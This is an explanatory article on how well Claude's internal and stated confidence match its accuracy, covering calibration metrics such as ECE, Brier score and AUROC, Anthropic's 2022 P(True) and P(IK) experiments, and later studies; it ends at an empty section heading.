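# Calibration of Claude's internal and verbalized confidence

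## What calibration means and how a model's confidence is measured

Claude, Anthropic's family of large language models, can give wrong answers that read as fluently as right ones. Calibration is how closely the confidence attached to a set of answers matches the share of them that are correct. If Claude attaches 80% confidence to a thousand answers and about 800 are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 600 are right, it is overconfident.

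Internal confidence is an estimate of how likely an answer is to be correct, which researchers derive from the model's probabilities, its activations (the numbers its network computes as it works) or repeated samples of its answers. Verbalized confidence is the number or phrase the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. A model can be well calibrated on one and poorly calibrated on the other, so "Claude is well calibrated" means little without specifying which kind of confidence was measured.

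A user can't decide whether to trust a given answer from the model's accuracy alone. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are each right 90% of the time. If the first model is less confident on the questions it gets wrong, a user can pick out those answers and check them, but if the second sounds equally confident throughout, its confidence doesn't help the user find its errors.

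Anthropic treats calibration as part of honesty. In January 2026, when it announced Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how it wants Claude to behave, Anthropic wrote of "the high standards of honesty we want Claude to hold". It addresses uncertainty more plainly in its *Glossary* for developers, where it writes that an honest AI will "acknowledge its limitations and uncertainties when appropriate". This statement requires a behaviour but sets no numerical target.

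### From ten answers to a score

Suppose a model gives ten answers, each at 90% confidence, and seven are right. Its mean confidence is 90% and its accuracy is 70%. Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy, which here is 20 percentage points. A negative result means the model is underconfident.

Calibration is a property of large sets of answers, so one confident mistake doesn't show that a source is miscalibrated. Even ten answers are too few. A source whose 90% claims are true nine times in ten in the long run will still get seven or fewer out of ten right about 7% of the time by chance.

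The mean can also hide errors that point in opposite directions. Add ten more answers at 50% confidence, seven of them right again. Mean confidence over all twenty is now 0.7, accuracy is 0.7, and overconfidence comes out at exactly zero, although the model was 20 points too sure on one half and 20 points too unsure on the other. The expected calibration error (ECE) catches this. It sorts answers into groups, usually called bins, by their confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy inside each group, drops the sign, and averages the gaps with each group weighted by its size:

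$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *N* is the number of answers, *M* is the number of groups, *B<sub>m</sub>* is one of the groups, acc is its share of right answers and conf is its mean confidence. The twenty answers have an ECE of 0.2. ECE ignores the sign of the gap between accuracy and confidence, so it cannot show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. For this reason, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) also reports overconfidence. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each group. Perfectly calibrated groups lie on the diagonal, and overconfident groups fall below it.

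The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. In the original ten answers, the seven right ones contribute 0.01 each and the three wrong ones 0.81 each, for a mean of 0.25. A model that wrote "50%" beside every answer would also score 0.25, regardless of how many it got right. If the model had said 70% for each of the original ten answers, it would have scored 0.21.

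A little algebra shows why the Brier score rewards honest reporting. If an answer has a true chance *q* of being right and the model states *p*, the expected score is

$$(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The first term vanishes only when *p* equals *q*, so the true probability gives the best average score. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. ECE is not one, because a model can get an ECE of zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, which doesn't help a user decide which answers to doubt.

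### Calibration without discrimination

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whether or not the numbers are accurate. Someone who guesses at random on four-option questions and always states 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated, because one guess in four is right, but has no discrimination, because every answer gets the same number. Putting 0.25 for both *p* and *q* in the formula above gives an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this score as the baseline for its multiple-choice test. A model that scores worse would have done better by guessing at random and stating 25% each time.

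The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose three right answers have confidences of 95%, 90% and 60%, and two wrong ones have 80% and 50%. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, all but the pairing of 60% with 80%, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Halving every confidence doesn't change the AUROC, because only the order counts. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

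The measures can rank the same behaviour in opposite ways, as four small cases show.

| Case | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers at 90%, seven right | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Ten answers at 70%, seven right | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| Seven right answers at 60%, three wrong ones at 40% | −0.16 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 1.0 |
| Four-option guesser, always 25% (expected values) | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.5 |

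The model that said 60% when right and 40% when wrong has the worst ECE in the table and the best Brier score. Its numbers are poor as probabilities, but anyone who noticed the pattern could use them to separate right answers from wrong ones without error. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration, because the numbers themselves may be meaningless. Which measure is more useful depends on the application. A hospital that sends the least confident tenth of answers to a doctor needs only the ranking, while a user who reads "90%" on a screen needs the number itself to be accurate. Miscalibration is also easier to fix than poor ranking, since someone with past results can rescale the numbers, but rescaling can't separate answers that all have the same confidence.

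The guesser's 0.1875 is a better score than the 0.21 of the model that got seven out of ten right and stated 70% confidence, because the second term of the formula, *q*(1 − *q*), is largest at 50% accuracy and shrinks toward zero when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. The Brier score therefore mixes calibration with discrimination and with the difficulty of the questions. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) warns of the score "potentially conflating the two", meaning accuracy and calibration, and reports ECE next to it. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), the Anthropic paper that opened this line of work, describes the effect at low accuracy. Its small models almost always failed at writing code, so low confidence across the board was enough to give them a good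 Brier score. Two Brier scores are comparable when the questions are the same, but even then a difference between them may come from accuracy.

### Why ECE values from different papers do not line up

ECE has a different weakness, which is that it depends on how the answers are grouped. In the earlier example, ten answers were given at 90% confidence and ten at 50%, and seven in each set were right. Treating the two sets as separate groups gives an ECE of 0.2. Putting all twenty answers in one group gives an ECE of zero, because the overconfidence in one set cancels the underconfidence in the other. Very small groups tend to make the ECE too high, because chance alone can create a gap between confidence and accuracy when a group has few answers.

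The effect is milder in real data. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) recomputed the ECE of one model's confidence scores under five grouping rules. With 5, 10, 15 and 20 groups of equal width, the ECE was 0.133, 0.143, 0.149 and 0.156. With ten groups of equal size, it was 0.141. The original scores and two corrected versions ranked in the same order under all five rules, which is some reassurance for comparisons within one paper. Small differences between papers are less trustworthy because they could come from different grouping rules.

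Studies of Claude and its forerunners group predictions in different ways. Kadavath and colleagues use ten groups with equal numbers of predictions. For multiple choice, they count only the option the model rates most likely, which they note gives a larger ECE than counting every option. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use ten groups of equal width. Michael and colleagues use ten groups plus an eleventh for answers at exactly 100% confidence.

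That eleventh group matters because models tend to report the same few numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, none of them Claude, for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, and found that each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its reports. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reported exactly 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. Most groups are therefore nearly empty, and the ECE depends on how the grouping rule treats two or three numbers.

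### Base models, post-training and temperature

The probabilities behind these scores depend on which stage of training produced the model. A base model has learned only to predict the next piece of text from the preceding text, and Anthropic's glossary describes such models as not inherently good at answering questions. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. It includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rank alternative texts and the training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. The public version of Claude is always a post-trained model, so a finding about a base model may not apply to it, and reinforcement learning in particular can worsen calibration. Temperature is a number that flattens a model's probabilities when it is above 1 and sharpens them when it is below 1. The calculation raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and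 rescales the results to sum to one. At a temperature of 2.5, a split of 90% to 10% between two options becomes roughly 71% to 29%, so the same option remains more likely.

### Ways to read a model's confidence

The most direct signal is the probability that the model gives to its own words. Models read and write in tokens, fragments that average about 3.5 English characters for Claude, and at each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities along an answer gives the probability of the whole sequence:

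$$P(\text{answer})=P(w_1)\times P(w_2\mid w_1)\times\cdots\times P(w_n\mid w_1,\dots,w_{n-1})$$

Here *w*<sub>1</sub> to *w<sub>n</sub>* are the answer's *n* tokens, and the question is in the model's context at every step. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 multiply to 0.65. Because this product penalizes longer answers, some researchers take its *n*-th root, which turns 0.65 into 0.87. Wording also affects the score. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer, but the model's probability is split between them. Kadavath and colleagues avoided this by giving the model lettered options, so that each answer was a single letter.

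Researchers can measure confidence without looking inside the model by checking how often repeated samples agree. They ask the same question many times, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary, and count how often the most common answer appears. This requires one run of the model per sample, and for free-form answers someone must decide which ones mean the same thing. A model that repeats the same misconception twenty times will look certain. Disagreement may come from a gap in the model's knowledge or from a question with several good answers, and the standard calibration scores do not distinguish the two.

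P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a proposed answer being correct. The researcher shows the model a question and an answer, offers "True" and "False" as lettered options, and reads the probability of the letter for "True". Because the model judges the answer with a single letter, this method avoids the problem of probability being split among different wordings of the same answer, even when the answer is a whole computer program.

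P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model knows the answer to a question, predicted before it proposes one. In the 2022 work, this prediction came from a small extra output added to the network and trained on the model's own record of successes and failures. Because P(IK) applies to the question rather than to one particular answer, as P(True) does, it is compared with the share of the model's sampled answers that are correct.

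A stated number is the easiest confidence signal to collect and works on almost any task, but it is also the easiest to disturb. Dai and Wang changed only the scale and found that confidence separated right from wrong answers better on a scale of 0 to 20 than on the usual 0 to 100, in every model they tried. When they raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the reports stayed bunched near the top instead of spreading over the new range. This suggests that a stated "95" partly reflects a habit of using round numbers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that a stated number reflects two abilities at once, having a usable internal signal and putting it into words correctly.

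The second of these abilities, faithful expression, means that the confidence a model expresses matches its internal confidence, whether or not either matches its accuracy. For example, a model is unfaithful if it writes "I am 95% sure" when its samples agree 60% of the time. Its stated confidence is still well calibrated if such answers are right 95% of the time.

Few people ask a model for a percentage in ordinary use. They see hedges, such as "probably" or "I think", and sometimes abstention, where the model declines to answer or says it doesn't know. To score a hedge, a researcher must either translate it into a number or compare error rates with and without it. Abstention gives only a single bit of information, and it doesn't always reflect doubt. In the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, many refusals came on questions about the exact wording of well-known books, and most of those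 were about copyright rather than doubt. The researchers scored every refusal as a random guess at 25%, reasoning that dropping refusals would make the models that refuse most often on hard questions look better than they are.

### What outsiders can read from Claude

Anthropic's public interface does not expose token probabilities. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page, for developers moving code over from OpenAI, lists the setting that requests them, `logprobs`, as ignored and the matching response field as always empty. *Create a Message*, Anthropic's reference page for the native interface, has no setting for them, and its sample response consists of the text, the reason the model stopped and usage counts. People who have only the public interface therefore cannot use sequence probabilities or the exact form of P(True). They also cannot use P(IK) or any other method that needs activations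 or extra training, because the interface returns only the finished output. People inside Anthropic can use all of these methods.

Outsiders can still measure Claude's confidence through the number it states, its hedging, its abstentions and repeated sampling. Sampling has become more restricted. Each request through the compatibility layer returns one answer, so twenty samples take twenty requests. The layer also caps temperature at 1, and on Claude 4.7 and later models it rejects lower values. Anthropic's *Release notes* for October 2026 warn that temperature settings can cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5 as well.

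A fixed temperature of 1 lets an outsider approximate P(True) by asking "true or false?" repeatedly and counting the "true" answers, because the model picks tokens in proportion to its unaltered probabilities at that setting. The estimate is rough with twenty requests, typically off by about ten points if the real probability is 70%. It may also measure something slightly different on the newest models. Users cannot turn off adaptive thinking, a mode in which the model decides when and how much to reason, on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. The count can therefore reflect the conclusions of many separate chains of reasoning, whereas the 2022 method read a single probability directly from the model.

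Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards that developers published for nine recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them. They present the review as an illustration and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases.

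## Anthropic's 2022 tests of whether models can judge their own answers

In July 2022 Anthropic published a long series of calibration experiments on its own language models. Kadavath and colleagues tested whether a model can tell which of its answers are right, and they could read every token probability, which outsiders can't do with Claude. They started with multiple-choice questions and later asked a model about answers it had just written. The second half of their paper builds on these tests by training models to predict P(IK), the probability that they know the answer to a question.

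The 2022 tests mainly used four base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each model had learned to predict text from 850 billion tokens, about a tenth of them code. The only assistants tested were RLHF models, in one short experiment. None of the models was Claude, which Anthropic first released publicly on 14 March 2023, according to *Introducing Claude* (2023).

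### Choosing among lettered options

In the first experiments, Anthropic's researchers gave a model a question, a list of options marked (A), (B), (C) and so on, and the word "Answer:". They used the probability the model assigned to each letter as its confidence in that option. The questions came from BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks from many research groups, and from MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), QuALITY (reading comprehension) and LogiQA (logic).

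In this format, the largest models were well calibrated on all five. Calibration improved with model size in almost every case, and improved further when the prompt included five solved examples ("5-shot") rather than none ("zero-shot").

The way base models learn gives one reason to expect this. Training penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If a letter is right with probability *q* and the model gives it probability *p*, the expected penalty is

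$$-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

This is lowest when *p* equals *q*, so the training penalty is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. It doesn't guarantee calibration on exam questions, which may differ from the training text. It also rewards the model for predicting what a text says next, whether or not the text is true.

Calibration depended a good deal on question format. It was worse with BIG-bench's default format, which lists the options without letters and requires the model to write out the full text of its choice.

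Across the BIG-bench tasks, Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable link between a model's accuracy and its calibration error, so easy questions alone don't explain the good calibration. Their largest model was well calibrated even on LogiQA, which was hard for it.

### "None of the above"

The probabilities of lettered options add up to one, so a model can do well by comparing the options with one another. If all of them are wrong, the least implausible can still get a high probability. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) measured this in a later group of models after removing every correct choice. Mean confidence in the chosen option was still 49% to 71% on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and 74% to 87% on two other datasets.

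Kadavath and colleagues looked for the same weakness by replacing the last option of each question with "none of the above". On MMLU, which has four options per question, this option was (D), so "none of the above" was correct exactly when the original (D) had been. Accuracy fell sharply. Calibration also got worse, especially for (D), because even the 52-billion-parameter model picked "none of the above" too rarely. The bias remained with both five and twenty examples in the prompt.

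Some of that drop may occur because the swap can make a question ambiguous. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) give the example of an embryology question whose right answer is "a fetus". Once that option is gone, "an embryo", the stage just before, looks like a reasonable choice. They used a language model to filter out unsuitable questions, then tested 28 newer models on the rest. They also tested replacing a wrong option with "none of the above" separately from replacing the right answer, two cases that the 2022 experiment had mixed.

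| Accuracy | Standard questions | Phrase replaces a wrong option | Phrase replaces the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.2% | 76.0% | 20.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 88.0% | 82.1% | 38.4% |
| Average of 28 models | 73.8% | 67.4% | 35.0% |

Nearly all the drop in performance occurs when "none of the above" is correct. Two Claude models released in 2024 still had this problem, even though the prompt told them to reason step by step before answering. Claude 3 Haiku scored below the 25% expected from random guessing.

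Tam and colleagues could read token probabilities for one OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini. When the phrase replaced the right answer, the model's accuracy fell from 89% to 49%, but its confidence in the letter it chose, measured without step-by-step reasoning, fell by only about three points on average.

More recent models pick "none of the above" much more reliably when the wrong options are obviously wrong. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, models did so on 93% to 100% of lists filled with random choices. On lists that kept the plausible wrong options written for each question, the rate was 79% to 88% for HotpotQA and 7% to 37% for cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

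### One answer at a time, true or false

A simpler test of whether a model can judge an answer on its own merits is to show it one answer and ask whether it is true. Kadavath and colleagues turned each multiple-choice question into two true-or-false questions, one proposing the right answer and the other proposing a wrong option picked at random. Half the proposed answers were therefore true, so guessing would score 50%.

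The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated on the BIG-bench version except near the extremes, where it was overconfident. Answers it rated almost certainly false were true more often than it predicted, and answers it rated almost certainly true were true less often. The MMLU version gave similar results. Both accuracy and calibration improved with model size.

This result is a little odd given the failure on "none of the above", because a model that can judge each option separately should be able to notice when all of them are wrong. The most natural reading is that the model had usable information about each option but was bad at expressing it through that phrase. The researchers chose the true-or-false format for the harder task of self-evaluation because it avoids the phrase.

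### How P(True) works

To measure P(True), the researchers first gave the model an open question, with no options, and sampled an answer at a temperature of 1. They then put the question and the sampled answer into a new prompt. With a different question from the ones in the paper, a shortened version looks like this:

```
Question: What is the capital of Australia?
Proposed Answer: Sydney
Is the proposed answer:
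(A) True
(B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A)" as the next token. The researchers compared this probability with whether the sampled answer was correct.

The researchers used five main tests, two of which require long answers. On HumanEval the model writes short computer programs, and on GSM8k it writes full solutions to school mathematics problems. The short-answer tests are TriviaQA (general knowledge), Lambada (supplying the missing word in a passage) and basic arithmetic.

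### What the examples in the prompt change

When the prompt contained no examples from the task, P(True) was poorly calibrated and often stayed close to 50%. The 52-billion-parameter model still discriminated between its right and wrong answers, giving noticeably higher values to the right ones. On arithmetic, nearly every answer scored above 50%, including the wrong ones.

Kadavath and colleagues call this condition zero-shot, but the prompt contained six solved examples. They wrote these by hand, used the same six for every task, and report that this was the first prompt they tried. In the "20-shot" condition, they replaced these with 20 examples drawn from the test itself, and calibration became reasonably good.

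The extra examples mainly improved calibration and did much less for AUROC. A likely explanation is that they show the model how often answers on this task are right. Three of the six handwritten examples are true and three are false, which suggests a 50% success rate whatever the task. Suppose a model gives an answer probability *p* on the assumption that half of all answers are right, when the real share is *r*. The corrected probability *p′* follows from the odds:

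$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{r}{1-r}$$

If *p* is 0.8 and only a tenth of the answers are right, *p′* is about 0.31. The adjustment moves every probability in the same direction and keeps their order, so calibration can improve a great deal while AUROC stays the same. Twenty random examples with their correct labels would let the model roughly estimate *r*. This explanation fits the pattern, but the paper doesn't test it.

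The 20-shot result shows good calibration only when the model has just seen how it, or something like it, performs on the same test. A person with a new question usually doesn't have 20 graded answers to similar questions, so the poor calibration with the fixed prompt may be closer to what a user would get from these base models.

### Showing the model its other attempts

The researchers also improved P(True) by sampling five answers to the same question, listing all five in the prompt as "brainstormed ideas", and asking the model to judge one of them. For the Australian question, the list might be Canberra, Sydney, Canberra, Canberra, Melbourne, with Sydney as the answer to judge.

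This helped considerably on the short-answer tests. The list shows the model which other answers it might have given and how often each came up. A researcher could get similar information by counting repeated samples, but the model can also evaluate the answers and doesn't have to favor the most common one.

The gain was smaller on HumanEval and GSM8k. Two correct programs can look quite different, so matching answers in a list of five are hard to count. In a separate analysis, Kadavath and colleagues found that their larger models often solved the same HumanEval problem in several correct ways, so varied samples were a poor sign that a model couldn't solve the problem.

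Agreement among samples can also mislead when the model holds a misconception. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 for three further answers to each of 99 trivia questions. Its original answers included eight errors, and for two of these, all three new answers repeated the mistake. Samples like these would give the model no alternative answer to consider.

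### Keeping only the answers the model accepts

One practical way to get fewer wrong answers is to discard every answer with a P(True) of 0.5 or less. When Kadavath and colleagues did this with the 52-billion-parameter model, the remaining answers were much more likely to be right than its answers overall. The gap was clear on a range of tasks and grew with model size, though they present these results mostly as charts without exact values.

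The filter depends on calibration as well as discrimination. On arithmetic with the fixed prompt, almost all answers scored above 0.5, so the filter would have removed very few errors, however well the scores ranked the answers. Accuracy among the answers kept also doesn't measure how many correct answers the filter removed.

The best prompt depended on the measure. The prompt that combined 20 examples with the model's other samples had the best Brier score on every test. The fixed prompt seems to have given higher accuracy among the answers kept than the 20 examples did on HumanEval and GSM8k, and the researchers suggest this may be because of the length of the answers.

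### Why a model's own answers are harder to judge

The true-or-false questions made from multiple-choice tests took their wrong answers from the tests, but in self-evaluation the model produces the wrong answers itself, because it gives them a fair amount of probability. A false belief that leads a model to write "Sydney" is likely to make it judge "Sydney" to be true as well. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that such samples may lie near the boundary between what the model would accept and what it would reject, or that the model may just be overconfident about its own work. They add that a language model usually has no explicit way to distinguish its own text from text written by others.

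Anthropic's researchers had models of each size judge answers from models of every other size, to see how much the source of an answer matters. Larger models were better judges, and answers from smaller models were easier to sort into right and wrong, whichever model did the judging. So when a larger model judges its own answers, it has better judgment but also more plausible errors to catch. In these experiments the better judgment had the stronger effect, and larger models were better at judging their own answers too.

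In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found the same two effects in 15 newer models, all post-trained and none of them Claude. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model checking mathematics solutions rejected 68% of the wrong ones from a small Llama model but only 17% of those from a stronger Qwen model. Weaker models made more surface errors, such as contradicting themselves. Stronger models tended to make an early mistake and then reason from it consistently, so their solutions looked sound.

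Zhou and colleagues also found that better problem-solvers were generally better checkers, but this link was weaker at the extremes. On hard mathematics problems, checking accuracy levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for chance. The improvement Anthropic saw in larger models in 2022 may therefore not continue on questions near the limit of what a model can do.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) later tested how well models, including the released Claude Sonnet 4, could reproduce human experts' grades for each step of solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Sonnet 4, which Anthropic has since replaced several times, marked most steps as correct no matter which model had written them. Its published scores imply that it accepted about 97% of the correct steps and caught about 44% of the wrong ones. It gave verdicts without probabilities, so these figures measure how well it told correct steps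 from wrong ones and can't show whether it was calibrated.

*Hard2Verify* nevertheless supports the idea that checking is easier than solving. When Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded their own solutions, they usually graded a larger share of the steps correctly than they had solved correctly. That is easy to achieve, though. If 60% of a solution's steps are right, a checker that approves every step grades 60% of them correctly, and it needs to flag only slightly more wrong steps than right ones to do better.

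### True, or what people say is true

All of these experiments counted an answer as correct if it matched the test's answer key or, for programs, passed the test's checks. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't distinguish the truth from what humans say. A base model learns by imitating human writing, and people also write the answer keys. A model that only predicted what a well-informed person would accept would therefore get the same calibration scores as one that predicted what was true. Telling the two apart would require questions that informed people get wrong but whose right answers are known from another source. The 2022 tests did not isolate such questions.

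TruthfulQA comes closest, because it sets popular misconceptions against the answers that careful people give. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated on it when choosing among lettered options, but that doesn't show that P(True) would catch a misconception the model had already given as its answer. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, ran a closer test on five small open models, each of which picked an answer and then judged it true or false. On ARC-Challenge, which consists of difficult science questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's judgment had an AUROC of 0.886, against 0.555 for the chosen option's average token probability. On TruthfulQA the figures were 0.667 and 0.593. The smallest model, TinyLlama, scored 0.363 on TruthfulQA with the standard prompt, so it usually rated its wrong answers as more likely to be true than its right ones.

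Mistakes in an answer key can also make a model look overconfident. Meyer and colleagues checked the 12 Claude Sonnet 5 answers that automatic scoring had marked wrong. They found that three were right and that one question, about the origin of French fries, had no settled answer. Correcting the three scores and removing that question left the eight errors mentioned above.

### P(True) after 2022

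*Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026) describes P(True) as still a popular baseline, but its results have varied widely between tasks. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), three models judged their own answers to questions about tables, with AUROC between 0.51 and 0.61, close to chance. Google's Gemini scored 0.507 on this test, while its stated confidence, in words or numbers, scored 0.812. The models and prompts differ from those used in 2022, so this doesn't contradict Anthropic's results, but it means good self-evaluation on trivia and arithmetic is weak evidence about other kinds of question.

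The original procedure is also awkward to apply to models that reason before they answer. It reads the first token of the reply, but *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* points out that a reasoning model starts with a special marker for its thinking, so neither "True" nor "False" would normally appear there. A researcher has to look for the verdict later in the reply, after the model's reasoning may already have settled it.

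Claude Sonnet 5's token probabilities were not available, so Meyer and colleagues asked the model to write P(True) as a number in a second request. This is technically verbalized confidence, although the question is the one from 2022. The numbers separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.959, and their ECE was 0.075. For the same answers, the AUROC fell to 0.927 when the researchers paraphrased the question and to 0.909 when they asked for the probability of being wrong. Only eight of the 99 answers were wrong, so differences of that size could easily be chance.

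## Anthropic's 2022 experiment in training models to predict what they know

In the second half of their paper, Kadavath and colleagues trained their base models to predict P(IK) from the question alone, whereas P(True) requires an answer to judge.

### Building the predictor

The researchers first measured how often the model got each question right. They sampled 30 answers to every question in the TriviaQA training set, at a temperature of 1, and checked them against the answer key. The check compared text strings, so they began each prompt with ten other trivia questions and answers to make the model reply in the expected format.

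If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the question appeared in the training data 30 times, 20 times labeled "I know" and 10 times labeled "I don't know". The training used the same logarithmic penalty that base models learn from, so the average penalty for this question is lowest when the predictor outputs 2/3, the share of right answers. The penalty is 0.64 at that output, compared with 0.69 at 0.5 and 0.84 at 0.9. The repeated labels therefore train the predictor to output a success rate, even though each label is only a yes or a no.

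The prediction came from an extra output called a "value head", which is separate from the outputs for the next token. Training adjusted both the head and the rest of the model, using the head's output only at the last token of each question. The head produces a number at every token, though, so a researcher can also read P(IK) partway through a text.

Anthropic's researchers also tried training the model to state its confidence in words. They asked it "With what confidence could you answer this question?" and trained it to reply with 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. They hoped that a model trained this way would adapt to new kinds of questions when given a few examples in the prompt. Early experiments showed no major gains, so they continued with the value head, though they thought the verbal version was worth revisiting.

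### What carried over from trivia

On trivia questions kept out of training, P(IK) was very well calibrated in the larger models and less so in the smallest. The researchers then tested the trivia-trained predictor on other tasks and compared it with one trained on trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA (supplying the missing word in a passage) and writing Python functions. Neither predictor was trained on GSM8k, the school mathematics problems. The scores below are for the 52-billion-parameter model, and a question counts as known if more than half of the sampled answers were right.

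| Test | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8k | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The trivia-trained predictor separated known from unknown arithmetic questions better than it separated trivia questions, but it did little better than chance on LAMBADA. Transfer improved with model size, though even the largest model gained a lot from training on the other tasks. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) found a similar degree of transfer in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model whose P(IK) training used only science questions.

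GSM8k is the fairest test of whether broader training helps on an unfamiliar task, since it was new to both predictors. AUROC rose from 0.624 for the trivia-trained predictor to 0.752 for the broadly trained one. Calibration also improved, though the errors shifted from mostly underconfidence to overconfidence. The GSM8k Brier scores make both predictors look better than they are, because the model got most of the problems wrong and a low P(IK) usually scored well.

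### Good ranking with bad numbers

The predictor trained on trivia was often poorly calibrated on other tasks, and mostly underconfident. AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, so a predictor can rank questions well even if all its predictions are too low.

On arithmetic, the trivia-trained predictor already had an AUROC of 0.928, so training on arithmetic could improve the ranking only a little, but it cut the Brier score from 0.194 to 0.042. Most of that gain probably came from correcting the overall level of the predictions. On LAMBADA, the trivia-trained predictor gave uniformly low scores, which produced a Brier score of 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 from predicting 50% for every question. Its ranking was also poor, and rescaling the scores couldn't have fixed that.

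A more recent experiment suggests why ranking might transfer better than calibration. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the new predictor had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on topics excluded from training.

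They then compared the predictions with a second quantity, the consistency of the model's answers:

$$\text{consistency}=1-\frac{H}{\ln M}$$

Here *M* is the number of options and *H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities over them, a measure of how evenly they are spread. Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when the model always picks the same one. If a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its chance of being right is 1%, but its consistency is about 0.88.

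The trained confidence followed accuracy on questions close to the training data, but followed consistency on questions further from it. In one Qwen model tested on unfamiliar medical topics, confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The predicted confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, although the model reliably chose the wrong option on many questions.

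If Anthropic's predictor learned something similar, it could have ranked arithmetic questions well because the model's answers vary more on sums it can't do. That would not explain the uniformly low scores on LAMBADA. Like repeated sampling, such a predictor would also give high confidence to misconceptions the model consistently repeats.

### Source texts and hints

Kadavath and colleagues had trained P(IK) on questions without any accompanying information, so they could test whether it would change with useful information in the prompt. For example, the 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(IK) of 18% for the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" When they put a Wikipedia passage about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%.

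Relevant Wikipedia articles also raised P(IK) on average across TriviaQA, which supplies them with its questions. Shorter articles raised it more than longer ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them. These comparisons show that the prediction moved in the right direction, but not that 78% was the right figure.

For GSM8k, the researchers used worked solutions as hints and cut some of them short. P(IK) generally rose as more of the solution was shown, and it rose more steadily in the predictor trained on four tasks. The researchers also tested this predictor with bad hints, which were solutions by the 52-billion-parameter model that ended in a wrong answer, and irrelevant hints, which were solutions to other problems. Bad hints produced lower P(IK) scores than good hints did, but still misled the predictor to some extent. Irrelevant hints lowered P(IK).

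The irrelevant hints rule out the possibility that any extra text before the question raises the score. The bad hints were a harder test because the model had written the faulty reasoning itself.

### Self-knowledge or a sense of difficulty

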